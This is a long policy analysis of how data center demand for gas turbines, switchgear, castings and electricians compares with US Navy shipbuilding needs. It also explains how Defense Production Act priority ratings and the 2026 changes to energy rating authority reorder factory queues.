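In about six months, Crusoe bought as many engines as the Navy would need for seven destroyers. The Navy has recently ordered roughly eight engines a year for its destroyers, so Crusoe's purchases equal more than three years of those orders. Power companies want the engine too. GE Vernova agreed to supply the XPRESS to Kindle Energy for a Colorado plant that will run when electricity demand peaks.

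The naval and land engines are not identical. The 29 land engines total one gigawatt, or about 34 megawatts each, which fits the newest version, the LM2500+G4. Rogers says it produces 33 percent more power than the original in the same space on a ship. The destroyers use the original, which has one fewer compressor stage. Some parts therefore differ, but both versions need similar blades, disks and test equipment.

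GE Aerospace assembles the LM2500 in Cincinnati, with parts from 120 suppliers in 26 states. GE Vernova, its former sister business, assembles the XPRESS units in Veresegyház, Hungary, where workers mostly package an engine with a generator and controls. Making the engine takes the workshops and test cells of a jet engine maker, so GE Aerospace almost certainly supplies the cores for both. Rogers expects significant demand from both marine and industrial customers, which also suggests that one factory serves both.

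Aviation Week's 2026 article *How AI's Growing Power Grab Is Affecting Engine MRO* says near-term delivery slots for GE Vernova's land-based LM2500 are hard to come by. It doesn't mention naval engines, which GE Aerospace sells separately. GE Aerospace took the Navy's latest order well after the data center boom began, and it says it is increasing production for the fleet. In 2026 it announced $115 million of spending in Cincinnati, partly on test cells, though airline engines will use much of that capacity. The company's 2025 announcement of the Navy order gives no delivery date, so outsiders would have trouble noticing a delay of a few months.

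Data center builders can also use old airliner engines, which reduces some of the demand for the LM2500. ProEnergy has delivered more than a gigawatt of refitted CF6 engines to two data center customers, Tom's Hardware reports. FTAI Aviation plans to produce 100 land units in 2027, mostly from the engines of older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. An engine executive told Aviation Week that this would hardly affect airlines because the first 10 or 20 engines are few compared with the roughly 200 of these types that owners dismantled in 2025, but FTAI's 2027 target is half that number. Airlines that rely on parts from dismantled engines have more reason to worry than the Navy does.

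### Switchgear that has to survive an explosion

A destroyer also generates its own electricity with three smaller gas turbines from Rolls-Royce, and switchboards distribute the power to radars, weapons and pumps. The current version of the Arleigh Burke, Flight III, has larger generators and distributes power at 4,160 volts, mainly to run a new radar. Part of its switchgear is therefore in the same medium-voltage class as a data center's.

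The two products are still very different. Naval equipment has to keep working after a mine or torpedo explodes nearby, so engineers hit small items with a swinging hammer and set off explosives in the water beside a barge carrying large ones. A breaker can fail the test by opening accidentally. The equipment also has to resist vibration and salt, avoid interfering with the ship's electronics, and fit in a cramped compartment. A supplier that changes a part may have to repeat some of the tests. The defense contractors Leonardo DRS and L3Harris are among the main American makers of naval switchboards and breakers.

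Shipyards can't install commercial switchgear where the Navy requires shock-tested equipment, and data center builders gain nothing from that testing. The two buyers therefore rarely want the same production slot, though their suppliers may need the same relays, vacuum bottles and engineers.

Some large companies serve both markets. Rolls-Royce makes the destroyers' generators and is also one of the three diesel makers with waits of up to two years. But the turbines in those generators come from a line of aircraft engines built in Indianapolis, while the company makes its data center diesels in Germany and South Carolina, so a long wait for one does not lengthen the wait for the other.

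The overlap is closer at Caterpillar. Each Virginia-class attack submarine carries one emergency diesel engine, from the same Caterpillar series that many data centers use for backup power. The Navy wants two of these submarines a year, so it needs two engines a year. Amazon's planned North Carolina campus alone would have several hundred diesel units. Caterpillar could fill the Navy's order first every year without noticeably delaying any data center's order.

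A switchgear maker can easily fit in small naval orders, but when its order books are full, it may decide that two shock-tested cabinets are not worth the engineering time and stop bidding for naval work. The Navy would then have to find and approve another supplier, which takes far longer than waiting for a late delivery. There is no public evidence that data center demand has driven out a naval supplier this way, but losing a supplier is probably a bigger danger to the Navy than having its orders delayed.

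GE Vernova also sells to governments. Its annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K*, warns shareholders that the U.S. government could use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept defense contracts and put them first, even if it lost revenue by doing so.

### Castings, copper and steel

Demand from warships and data centers overlaps more in turbine parts than in finished turbines. Chris Celtruda, who runs the turbine parts company Chromalloy, told an Aviation Week conference that "all the manufacturers share the same supply base" for castings, forgings and coatings. In *How AI data centres' thirst for power are putting a strain*, Kirby and Lakaj, who advise aerospace investors, call the diversion of manufacturing capacity to data centers the main cause of disruption at aircraft makers in late 2025.

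Kirby and Lakaj's main example is Airbus, which was short of engines from Pratt & Whitney. Since 2023, Pratt & Whitney has been dealing with a recall over defective metal in engines it had sold, which explains much of the shortage without data centers. Their own figures also suggest a smaller effect. GE Aerospace delivered 2,386 commercial engines in 2025, so Crusoe's whole order equals a little over 1 percent of that year's deliveries. The comparison leaves out the much larger turbines that power plants use, whose blades are heavier and harder to cast.

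Airlines are probably a bigger competitor for the Navy's castings than data centers are. In July 2026 GE Aerospace (2026) told investors that supply, more than demand, would limit its growth in 2027 and beyond. Its overdue shipments of spare parts for airline engines had grown 20 percent in three months. Commercial engine deliveries rose 26 percent from a year earlier, and defense deliveries rose 7 percent. That gap alone doesn't show that the military lost out to airlines, since it may have ordered less. Deliveries of the F110, a fighter engine, rose more than 50 percent after the company reorganized production of one critical part, so GE Aerospace can raise military output quickly when it concentrates on a particular engine.

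Copper and electrical steel matter much less. Copper trades on a world market, so when data centers buy heavily, a shipyard pays more but can still get it. The grain-oriented steel in transformer cores is scarce, but naval motors and generators mostly use a different type, which magnetizes about equally well in every direction. A destroyer's transformers are small enough that the whole fleet would need very little of the output of the mill in Butler.

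### Electricians and welders

Shipyards have struggled for years to find workers. *Outlining the Challenges to U.S. Naval Shipbuilding* (Daniels, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that American ship and boat building employed 145,700 people in June 2025, down from 198,700 in June 1980. *The Navy's Missing Welders Are Stocking Shelves* (Gilroy, 2026) puts the yards' shortage at 174,000 workers. Because that is more than the whole industry employs, it probably covers several years of hiring, and perhaps suppliers as well. Gilroy also cites a Navy official's estimate that 50 to 60 percent of new shipyard workers leave within a year.

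Shipyards compete for these workers mostly with shops and restaurants. Daniels and colleagues note that shipyard work is physical and often outdoors, and that it pays little more than jobs in air-conditioned stores. Gilroy finds that the pay gap has widened where the Navy paid for raises. Welders at Newport News, the Virginia yard that builds aircraft carriers and parts of submarines, now start at about $57,000, compared with a national median of $33,180 for cashiers. He argues that the remaining obstacle is training, because a cashier can't afford to train for months without a paycheck.

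Yards also take workers from each other. A yard building Coast Guard ships lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby shipyard raised wages with the Navy's help, according to Shelby Oakley of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress (*Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, 2026).

Data centers do compete with shipyards for some of the same workers, especially electricians, and can pay them much more. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt data center, a month's delay cost at least $6.7 million. The builder could pay 500 electricians an extra $5,000 each for a month, or $2.5 million in total, and come out ahead if the building opened two weeks sooner. A shipyard has no such margin. Labor makes up about 40 percent of a warship's price, according to Daniels and colleagues, so a 20 percent raise would add about 8 percent, or some $200 million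 on a $2.5 billion destroyer.

Location limits this competition for workers. Few welders or electricians with families will move from the Virginia coast to a building site in Texas, although some will travel for a few months of very high pay. The competition is probably strongest in Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, several growing transformer plants and the Newport News shipyard. Even there, the shipyard is a few hours' drive from most of the data centers. Neither Oakley nor Gilroy names data centers among the employers that shipyard workers leave for.

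### Shipyards and bases as grid customers

Shipyards and bases need the same substation transformers, commercial switchgear and backup generators as data centers. A submarine in dry dock can't run its reactor normally, so it needs electricity and a steady supply of cooling water from shore. If a yard's substation is too small or its switchgear fails, work on several ships can stop at once.

The Navy is rebuilding its four public shipyards, which maintain its nuclear-powered ships. *Why Power and Water Are Becoming the Navy Shipyard’s Most Important Weapons*, an article on the maritime trade site ShipUniverse, describes a $654.3 million contract for power and water systems at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Kittery, Maine. It also mentions a study of microgrids (local power systems that can run apart from the main grid) that could keep a yard operating for 14 days.

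Most of the money at Portsmouth will not go to scarce equipment. At Wood Mackenzie's base price, two 20 MVA transformers would cost about $2.6 million, or 0.4 percent of the contract. But if they arrive a year late, they can delay the new circuits that depend on them. Contractors can install pipes and cables while they wait, and the yard can keep its old substation running, so the delay would usually postpone the Navy's added capacity without stopping current work.

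Private companies now own and run the electrical systems on many American bases under long contracts with the armed forces. When one of these companies needs a transformer, it orders as a small utility would. Unless the order carries a priority rating, the manufacturer has little reason to fill it early, even though the transformer is for a military base.

The public shipyards were finishing work late well before the shortage. The Washington Examiner's *Navy attack submarine maintenance has been done on time just 11%* (2026) reports that GAO found the four yards missed their schedules on 89 percent of major attack submarine maintenance from fiscal 2016 through 2025. Data centers were not buying much electrical equipment for most of that decade, so better substations could prevent only some of the delays.

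### Why warships are late

Oakley testified in April 2026 that Flight III destroyers were running 22 to 58 months behind schedule, compared with 8 to 33 months a year earlier. The first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles and is the Navy's top purchasing priority, was at least 18 months late. Yards were building Virginia-class submarines at about half the rate the Navy wanted.

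GAO has given much the same explanations for two decades. The Navy often starts building before it finishes the design. On the Constellation-class frigate, the functional design was only 87 percent complete more than three years after construction began, and the Navy has canceled four of the six ships it had ordered. The yards lack skilled workers, and many have old or cramped facilities. GAO's *Shipbuilding and Repair* (2025) found that the Defense Department had spent more than $5.8 billion on the shipbuilding industry over ten years without fully determining whether the money helped.

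Daniels and colleagues broadly agree. They add that the Navy's frequent changes of plan discourage yards and suppliers from investing, and that closures have left only seven yards building the main fleet. Destroyers took about five years to build in the 2000s and take about nine in the 2020s. Much of that increase came before data centers were large buyers of turbines or switchgear.

Electrical equipment plays a small part in these accounts. Both GAO and CSIS point to weak suppliers, some of which make electrical parts, but neither ranks a shortage of switchgear, generators or transformers among the main causes. Daniels and colleagues describe one electrical problem, on the Flight III destroyers, but it arose from technical trouble with the new radar rather than a shortage of equipment. Engineers had to redesign the ships' electrical and cooling systems, which delayed sea trials.

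The Columbia is the clearest case of late electrical equipment delaying a warship. In 2024 Navy officials blamed its delay partly on Northrop Grumman's late delivery of the steam turbine generators and partly on a late bow section. The generators supply the ship's electricity and power its propeller. Northrop Grumman makes them at a California plant that specializes in naval machinery, so data center orders are very unlikely to have pushed them back. The case still shows that late generators can help delay even the Navy's most important ship.

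No public record identifies a warship or base project that ran late because data centers bought the equipment it needed, but such a case could exist without becoming public. In its 2025 study, GAO omitted sensitive information about subcontracts and some information about Bath Iron Works, one of the two yards that build destroyers. Suppliers also have little reason to announce that they served another customer first.

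Delays at the shipyards may also be hiding some competition for equipment. Suppose a destroyer's hull is scheduled to be ready for its engines in March 2029, but the yard is two years behind. Engines that arrive six months late will sit in a warehouse for eighteen months, and nobody will count them as a cause of delay. If the yards caught up with their schedules, the same six months could hold up the ship. The Navy's place in the turbine queue would therefore matter more if its other efforts to build faster succeeded.

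## How a priority rating moves an order ahead of others

A shipyard with a priority rating can get switchgear on time from a factory that has already promised its output to other customers. The procedure comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a Commerce Department regulation (15 CFR part 700) reprinted on the trade reference site CustomsMobile. The rating entitles the buyer to delivery by a specific date, and the supplier has to delay other customers only if it can't meet that date any other way.

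### From the Navy to the switchgear maker

Suppose the Navy buys a destroyer, and the shipyard needs a dozen switchgear cabinets by June 1, 2028. The Navy can put a priority rating on its contract because the Defense Department has made a program determination, a written finding that a program promotes the national defense, for ships. The Energy Department makes these findings for energy programs, and the Department of Homeland Security makes them for most others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) lists the approved programs and their symbols. The symbol for ships is A3, so the Navy's contract carries the rating DO-A3.

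The program symbol in a rating identifies the program and doesn't affect the order's rank. A transformer for a new substation at a Navy base, rated under C2, the symbol for military construction, has the same standing as switchgear for a destroyer. Equipment for a domestic energy project that the government had agreed to rate would also have the same standing. A private company that runs the electrical system on a base can therefore compete on equal terms with a shipyard if the military authorizes it to place rated orders.

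The shipyard's purchase order needs four things: the rating, a specific delivery date, an authorized person's signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date, because the factory's managers need a specific one to work out whose order has to move.

When the order arrives, the managers compare June 1 with their schedule. If they have an open week in April, or can add a night shift, they fit the cabinets in without delaying other orders. If they have no room, they must delay unrated orders, including ones they accepted long before. They may even have to divert another customer's goods that are partly built or ready to ship. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order on the use of ratings, confirms that a supplier must comply even when doing so harms its existing unrated customers.

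The shipyard can't use the rating to get equipment earlier than it needs it or to buy more than it needs. It can include ordinary switchgear for its offices on the same purchase order, but it has to mark which items are rated, and only those move ahead of other orders.

### What a factory may refuse

The factory has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and 10 for a DX order. A buyer can demand an answer in as little as six hours if a disaster has occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent. If the factory later discovers it will be late, it must tell the buyer immediately and give a new date.

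Normally the factory has to accept the shipyard's order. It can't charge the shipyard more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, and it can't refuse because a data center builder offers to pay extra or because its order book is full of unrated orders. But it must not promise a date it can't meet. If it couldn't finish before August even after postponing every unrated order, it has to reject the June 1 date and offer August. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for suppliers, likewise tells them to offer the next available date.

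A supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept its usual payment terms, if the buyer is a company that makes the same item itself, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't supply. Under the last exception, a factory that makes only commercial switchgear can turn down a Navy order for shock-tested cabinets. A company that already makes them can't refuse a rated order just because data centers are more profitable, but the rating rules don't require it to keep the product line open. Ratings therefore protect the Navy better against late deliveries than against losing a supplier.

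### Copper bars, spare parts and factory equipment

The switchgear maker must pass the rating on when it buys parts. Its order for busbars, the flat copper bars that carry current through the cabinets, is also rated DO-A3 and includes the same four elements. The busbar fabricator must then schedule that order under the same rules and rate its own purchases.

The regulation bars rated orders for copper raw materials, along with sand, gravel, scrap and a few other basic goods, unless the Commerce Department authorizes them. The fabricator therefore normally buys its metal at the market price like everyone else. Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* illustrates the law with an arms maker that receives its copper before commercial buyers do. The example fits the 1950s, but today the arms maker would need the department's authorization.

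Companies may leave the rating off small purchases if they can get timely delivery without it. The cutoff is $125,000 or half the government's simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is greater. That threshold rose to $350,000 in 2025, so the cutoff is now $175,000.

If the vacuum bottles for the Navy's circuit breakers won't arrive in time, but the factory has some in stock for a data center's cabinets, it has to use those for the Navy. It then has 90 days to place a rated order for replacements, which moves ahead of other customers' orders at the bottle maker. The replacement order can only be rated DO, even if the Navy's order was rated DX.

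A supplier can use the rating on an order it receives to get parts, packaging, services and routine maintenance supplies, but it needs separate permission to rate an order for production equipment or a plant expansion. A transformer maker with a military order, for example, can't automatically get a new drying oven ahead of other buyers.

Ratings also have no legal force abroad. GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a notice to suppliers, exempts international suppliers for this reason. The Defense Department can informally ask for priority delivery in countries that have signed security-of-supply arrangements with it, but these requests depend on the foreign company's goodwill. The regulation lists 16 such countries, including Japan and South Korea, home to several large transformer makers, but not Germany or Mexico. Canada has its own arrangement. Since the United States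 imports most of its large power transformers, ratings can't compel delivery of most of them. Ratings do apply to the LM2500 engines for destroyers, which come from Cincinnati.

### DX, DO and ties between equals

A DX order takes preference over DO and unrated orders, and a DO order takes preference over unrated ones, even if the factory accepted the lower-ranked order first.

| New order | Conflicts with | What the factory does |
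|---|---|---|
| DO | unrated order | Accepts the new order and delays the unrated one |
| DO | DO or DX order | Offers the earliest date that doesn't interfere |
| DX | unrated or DO order | Accepts the new order and delays the other |
| DX | DX order | Offers the earliest date that doesn't interfere |

Even among rated buyers, it therefore pays to order early. A second destroyer's order can't push back the first one's if both are DO.

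Conflicts can also arise after the factory has accepted both orders. Suppose its test equipment breaks down, and it can no longer finish both a DO order due on June 1 and another due on June 15 on time. It must serve the June 1 order first, even if it received the other one earlier. If both are due on the same day, the order it received first takes precedence. If that doesn't resolve the conflict, the factory should ask the Commerce Department for help.

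A buyer can also add a rating to an order it has already placed, and the factory must give that order preference from the day it receives the change. A utility that was next in line could therefore fall behind a shipyard that ordered later but then added a rating. A large change to a rated order counts as a new order, so the supplier can reconsider the delivery date.

DX is for programs of the highest national priority, and the Defense Department decides which programs qualify. The Columbia-class submarine holds a DX rating, and some Energy Department nuclear weapons programs are eligible. The list changes with the military's needs. According to the Hudson Institute, Defense Secretary Robert Gates approved DX in 2007 for mine-resistant vehicles, which protected troops in Iraq from roadside bombs and needed scarce steel. By 2024, the tank and vehicle program had no DX orders, and the Bureau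 of Industry and Security replaced that example in its regulation with missiles and space, where DX was more common.

DX puts an order first, but it can't make a supplier competent, as the Columbia's late turbine generators show.

### Asking the Commerce Department for help

A buyer who has trouble with a rated order can request special priorities assistance, usually on form BIS-999. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, applicants must show an urgent need and a reasonable effort to solve the problem themselves. Officials can help find a supplier, settle a conflict between two rated orders, or authorize a rating for something the rules don't normally cover, such as factory equipment. In the hardest cases, the Commerce Department can issue a directive, which takes precedence even over DX-rated orders. The department may refuse to help a company that mainly wants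 a lower price or an advantage over a competitor.

The government can help a contractor get equipment with a long queue by letting it place rated orders before the main contract is signed. In deciding whether to allow this, officials consider how likely the contract is, whether the item has a long lead time, and how the rated orders would affect suppliers and other programs. A shipyard could use this permission to claim a turbine slot before the Navy formally orders the ship, much as a hyperscaler claims one by paying a reservation fee. The shipyard takes a similar risk, because if the contract never comes, it must pay any cancellation costs and the government does not have to reimburse it.

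### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

Willfully breaking the rules is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) gives the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act as a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The 2024 update removed these figures and refers companies to the act. After an inadvertent mistake, the government usually sends a letter explaining what to correct, though ignoring the letter can count as a willful violation. The fine is small compared with a $10 million switchgear contract, so managers probably worry more about prison and their standing with the government as a customer.

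Under Section 707 of the act, a company isn't liable for damages or penalties that result directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds that order invalid. Suppose a factory's contract with a data center builder sets a penalty of $100,000 for each week of delay. If putting the Navy's cabinets first causes eight weeks of delay and a broken machine causes four more, the factory owes $400,000 rather than $1.2 million. It would need good records to show what caused each week of delay.

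Courts have read this protection broadly. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over jets that arrived late during the Vietnam War, when military production had priority, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that the manufacturer could rely on informal government requests for priority as well as on formal ratings.

The delayed customer usually bears the loss. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company that lost a valuable steel contract when the government took the mill's whole output during the First World War. A data center builder that lost its production slot to an order for a destroyer would probably also be denied compensation if it sued the government. It could buy insurance or negotiate a lower price in advance, but few buyers of commercial switchgear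 would think to.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act is permanent, as Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes, but most of the act is not. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that the stopgap bill extended the act, which would otherwise have expired on September 30, 2026. A separate House bill would extend it for five years, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

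A lapse in the Defense Production Act would probably affect the military least, because the regulation also relies on the Selective Service Act and related statutes, which provide separate authority for military priorities. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony by a Congressional Research Service analyst, describes a lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. Congress later extended the act retroactively to cover that period.

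### What rated orders cost everyone else

Suppose a plant makes 100 transformers a year and has 250 on order. A customer who orders today waits 2.5 years. Then suppose military buyers start placing 15 rated orders a year, all with delivery dates early enough to put them ahead of the existing queue. Only 85 slots a year remain for everyone else, so the new customer waits 250/85, or about 2.9 years, which is a little over five months longer.

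In general, let C be the plant's yearly output, R the number of rated orders that pass the queue each year, and Q the number of orders ahead of a new unrated customer. During a wait of W years, the plant makes C × W transformers. Rated buyers take R × W of them, and the rest must clear the Q orders ahead. So (C − R) × W = Q, which gives

W = Q/(C − R).

The table uses the same plant, with 250 orders ahead of the new customer.

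| Rated orders a year (R) | Wait for an unrated order | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 years | none |
| 2 | 2.55 years | 19 days |
| 15 | 2.9 years | 5 months |
| 30 | 3.6 years | 13 months |
| 50 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 80 | 12.5 years | 10 years |
| 95 | 50 years | 47.5 years |

The first few rated orders delay unrated orders only slightly, but each additional one adds more delay than the last. Going from no rated orders to one adds about nine days to the wait, while going from 80 to 81 adds about eight months. As R approaches C, the wait grows without limit, and at R = C the unrated queue stops moving. Beyond that point rated buyers must also wait, so a rating no longer guarantees prompt delivery. American officials had this problem in the Second World War, when they issued too many high ratings.

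The formula assumes that output stays constant, nobody cancels, rated orders arrive steadily, and every transformer takes one slot. Each assumption can fail:

- If the plant expands to 115 units a year, the extra output exactly offsets the 15 rated orders, and the wait stays at 2.5 years.
- If the 15 rated orders come only once, they add 15/100 of a year, or about eight weeks.
- If each military transformer needs twice the usual time in the ovens or on the drawing board, 15 of them take 30 slots, and the wait becomes 3.6 years.

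R also counts only the rated orders that move ahead of others. A Navy planner who orders a transformer three years before the base needs it would get it on time without a rating, so the order delays nobody. If the planner orders only one year ahead, the order moves ahead of about 150 others. Late planning by rated buyers therefore delays other customers more than the rating itself does.

The formula spreads the delay evenly across unrated orders, but the regulation doesn't specify which of them the factory must delay. Suppose the plant reserves half of its slots and half of its backlog for hyperscalers under framework agreements, and protects those deliveries. The 15 rated orders then take all their slots from the other 50. The remaining customers have 125 orders ahead of them and only 35 slots a year, so they wait 3.6 years, while the hyperscalers still wait 2.5. A small utility could lose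 its slot to a Navy order while a data center keeps its place.

A factory has reason to do this because hyperscalers place bigger orders and lose more from delay. Based on the earlier figures, an unexpected five-month delay would cost the builder of a 100-megawatt data center at least $35 million, and a utility with an idle $50 million substation about $1.5 million.

For most electrical equipment, though, the military's R is small. The two substation transformers in the earlier shipyard example would add less than three weeks at a plant of this size. The effect could be larger on a specialized line. If a factory built 40 LM2500 engines a year, the Navy's eight would take a fifth of its slots and make everyone else wait a quarter longer than they would with no rated orders. But the Navy has bought these engines under the priorities system for decades, so commercial buyers' current waits already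 include most of that effect, and new delays would come from additional rated orders.

### Millions of ratings, few records

*Defense Production Act* (Russell 2025), testimony for GAO, reports that federal agencies placed more than 2.5 million priority ratings from fiscal 2018 through 2024, or about 1,000 a day. Nearly all were for military goods and services. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500 over the same period, almost half for disaster recovery. Levin reports that after the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used 515 rated orders in about three months, partly to restore electrical systems.

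The total is a rough estimate that Defense Department officials based on the number of prime contracts they had awarded. It doesn't include the rated orders that contractors placed with their suppliers, or show how often a rating moved an order ahead of others. A contract for aircraft parts is rated whether or not another customer wants the same slot, and in many cases the supplier would have delivered on time anyway.

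Because DO ratings are so common, their value depends on who else is buying. At a plant that makes only naval machinery, nearly every order is rated, so a DO rating gives little advantage. At a commercial transformer factory, almost all other orders are unrated, so a single DO order can move ahead of hundreds of them. A DO rating therefore helps the armed forces most in the factories where they compete with utilities and data centers.

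Ratings don't always reach every supplier they should. Russell found that program offices and companies receiving rated orders from the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services didn't always understand that they had to pass the rating on. If a switchgear maker forgets to rate its order for vacuum bottles, the bottle maker will treat it as an ordinary purchase, and the Navy's cabinets may wait for parts even though they are first in line for assembly. Both departments have responded by training contracting officers and suppliers.

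During the COVID-19 pandemic, the health department used a $489.4 million rated contract to buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors. GAO found at the time that agencies couldn't reliably identify which of their contracts carried ratings, and in July 2021 the Office of Management and Budget set up a way to collect information on the COVID-related ones. The Hudson Institute looked for a single list of all uses of the Defense Production Act and found only partial accounts, most covering one title of the law.

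The Energy Department's August 2026 order requires its nuclear weapons agency to report the number and dollar value of its DO and DX orders every year. That would improve on the Defense Department's estimate, which is based on contract counts. The order also directs officials to check, where practicable, whether a new rating would conflict with another federal program, but it doesn't direct them to check for harm to private customers.

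Suppliers have to keep records of their rated transactions for at least three years, so many of them could work out which customers they delayed and for how long. No agency regularly publishes data on these delays, so although the government can estimate how many orders it has rated, it can't estimate how many weeks a utility or data center builder has waited as a result.

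## Who can issue ratings for energy projects and data centers

A utility or data center builder can't put a priority rating on its own order without authorization from a federal official, who needs a legal ground to give it. Civilian power projects have two possible grounds. Officials can find that a project belongs to a program that promotes the national defense, and then rate its orders under section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act, as the Navy does. Or they can use section 101(c), which Congress added in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, to increase domestic energy supplies. In 2026 President Trump gave more officials the power to use both. The act will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

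### National defense and domestic energy

The national defense route starts with a program determination. A 2012 executive order, which still governs who can use the Defense Production Act, lets the Energy Secretary make this determination for energy production and construction, distribution and use, and directly related activities. The program needs no military customer because the act's definition of national defense includes energy production and construction, so a gas plant in Ohio could qualify with no military base nearby.

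After making the determination, officials still need the power to rate the specific item. The 2012 order divides that power among departments by type of goods. The Energy Department covers fuel and electricity, and the Commerce Department covers most manufactured goods, including transformers and switchgear. To rate a transformer on national defense grounds, Energy relies on authority that Commerce has delegated to it.

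Section 101(c) covers equipment directly, and officials don't have to show that the project helps the national defense. They may give priority to materials, equipment and services in order to maximize domestic energy supplies, but they must first find two things:

- The goods are scarce, critical and essential to producing, transporting or conserving energy, or to building and maintaining energy facilities.
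- That work can't reasonably go ahead without using the power.

Officials could easily call a generator step-up transformer for a new gas plant scarce, since buyers waited well over two years on average in 2025, and the plant can't deliver electricity without one. The other finding, that the work can't reasonably go ahead without a rating, would be harder to make. JSHP, a Chinese manufacturer, has delivered some very large transformers to the United States in a year. If it offered the plant's owner a similar delivery time, the work could go ahead without a rating, unless officials ruled out Chinese equipment on security grounds.

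The Energy Department has had procedures for these findings since 1978, and its *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2008) updated them. A private company can apply under them without a government contract or a defense purpose, but it has to persuade officials that its project adds to the energy supply.

### How the authority spread in 2026

Until March 2026, two departments had to agree before anyone could use section 101(c). The Energy Secretary decided whether goods were critical and essential, and the Commerce Secretary decided whether they were scarce and whether a particular case justified using the power. Commerce, which runs the rating system for industry as a whole, could therefore block an energy rating.

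Trump removed that obstacle on March 13 with Executive Order 14391, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). It lets the Energy Secretary use section 101(c) independently of Commerce. It also clarifies his January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency, which seemed to require department heads to recommend emergency measures to the president. A secretary who already holds a delegated power can now use it directly. The law firm Covington expected that this could gradually move energy industrial policy from Commerce to Energy, with important consequences for grid equipment and data centers' power supplies.

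The Energy Department then revised its internal procedure in Order 544.1B, which it approved on August 5. Staff send a request through the head of their contracting office to the Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response, whose director approves program determinations and ratings with the agreement of the department's lawyers. The department's nuclear weapons agency issues its own ratings.

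The August order mentions the March change but still describes section 101(c) as a power split between two departments. It also directs the emergency response office to work with Commerce to secure "all necessary findings". Energy no longer needed Commerce's findings by then, so staff who follow the text closely may keep asking for them.

On September 8 Trump signed a second order, also titled *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act*, which added the Interior Secretary to the officials who can make program determinations for energy and use section 101(c). Interior manages federal land and offshore drilling leases, and one of its agencies runs large hydroelectric dams. For ratings on fuel and electricity themselves, the order limits Interior and Energy to the forms of energy "under their purview". It sets no such limit on section 101(c), so on paper the Interior Secretary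 could rate a transformer for a gas plant on private land.

The September order also gave all three secretaries full authority under section 101(c), so each can make every finding alone. A company that fails to persuade Energy could try Interior or Commerce. The act requires the president to coordinate energy priorities with national defense priorities, but the order doesn't require the secretaries to consult each other before issuing ratings.

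| Step in a section 101(c) rating | Before March 2026 | After March 13 | After September 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that goods are critical and essential | Energy | Energy | Energy, Interior or Commerce |
| Finding that goods are scarce and the power is needed | Commerce | Energy or Commerce | Energy, Interior or Commerce |

Suppose Energy rates a utility's transformer and Interior rates one for a dam, and a factory has room for only one of them next spring. Both orders are rated DO, so the factory schedules them by the ordinary rules for ties. If the secretaries disagreed about which project mattered more, the 2012 order would have sent the dispute to the president through his national security and homeland security advisers. Energy disputes now go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that Trump created in February 2025. The Interior Secretary chairs the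 council and the Energy Secretary is vice chair, so both parties to this dispute would lead the body reviewing it.

When a dispute affects military operations or national defense infrastructure, the National Security Council considers it too, and both councils must coordinate with the Defense Department. A dispute over whether a utility or a Navy base gets the next transformer would probably fall under this rule.

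The Department of the Interior published its own procedures on December 4. Its *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) copies Energy's regulations with minor edits. One part covers section 101(c) and another covers national defense orders. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026) reports that the department put the rule into effect immediately, without proposing it first, because of the energy emergency. The public has 60 days to comment.

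### Which orders could qualify

The law leaves officials a lot of discretion, and courts usually defer to the executive branch on national defense. The table therefore shows how strong the legal argument for each order is, not whether officials would approve it.

| Order | As a national defense program | Under section 101(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up transformer for a new power plant | good | strong |
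| Gas turbines for a data center's on-site generation | fair | good |
| Utility's substation transformer serving a data center | good | fair |
| Hyperscaler's own substation transformer | weak without a military link | weak |
| Private data center on leased military land | weak without a military link | weak |
| The military's own data center on a base | routine | unnecessary |

A hyperscaler's transformer is hard to fit under section 101(c) because it helps its owner consume electricity. A data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. The company could answer that a substation is an energy facility and that officials may give priority to building one. But Congress wrote the section to maximize energy supplies, so using it to add demand would be odd.

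The company could instead argue that its data center promotes the national defense. The Energy Secretary's authority to make program determinations covers energy "use," and the government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. But the act covers the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which fits repairs after a storm much better than building a data center to train AI models.

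A data center company has a stronger case under section 101(c) if it builds its own power plant, because turbines and step-up transformers for on-site generation add to the domestic energy supply, even if one customer uses all of it. Crusoe's 29 gas turbines, for example, would fit the section better than the transformers inside the data centers they serve. If officials followed this reading, data center builders would have another reason to generate their own power and join the queue for turbines.

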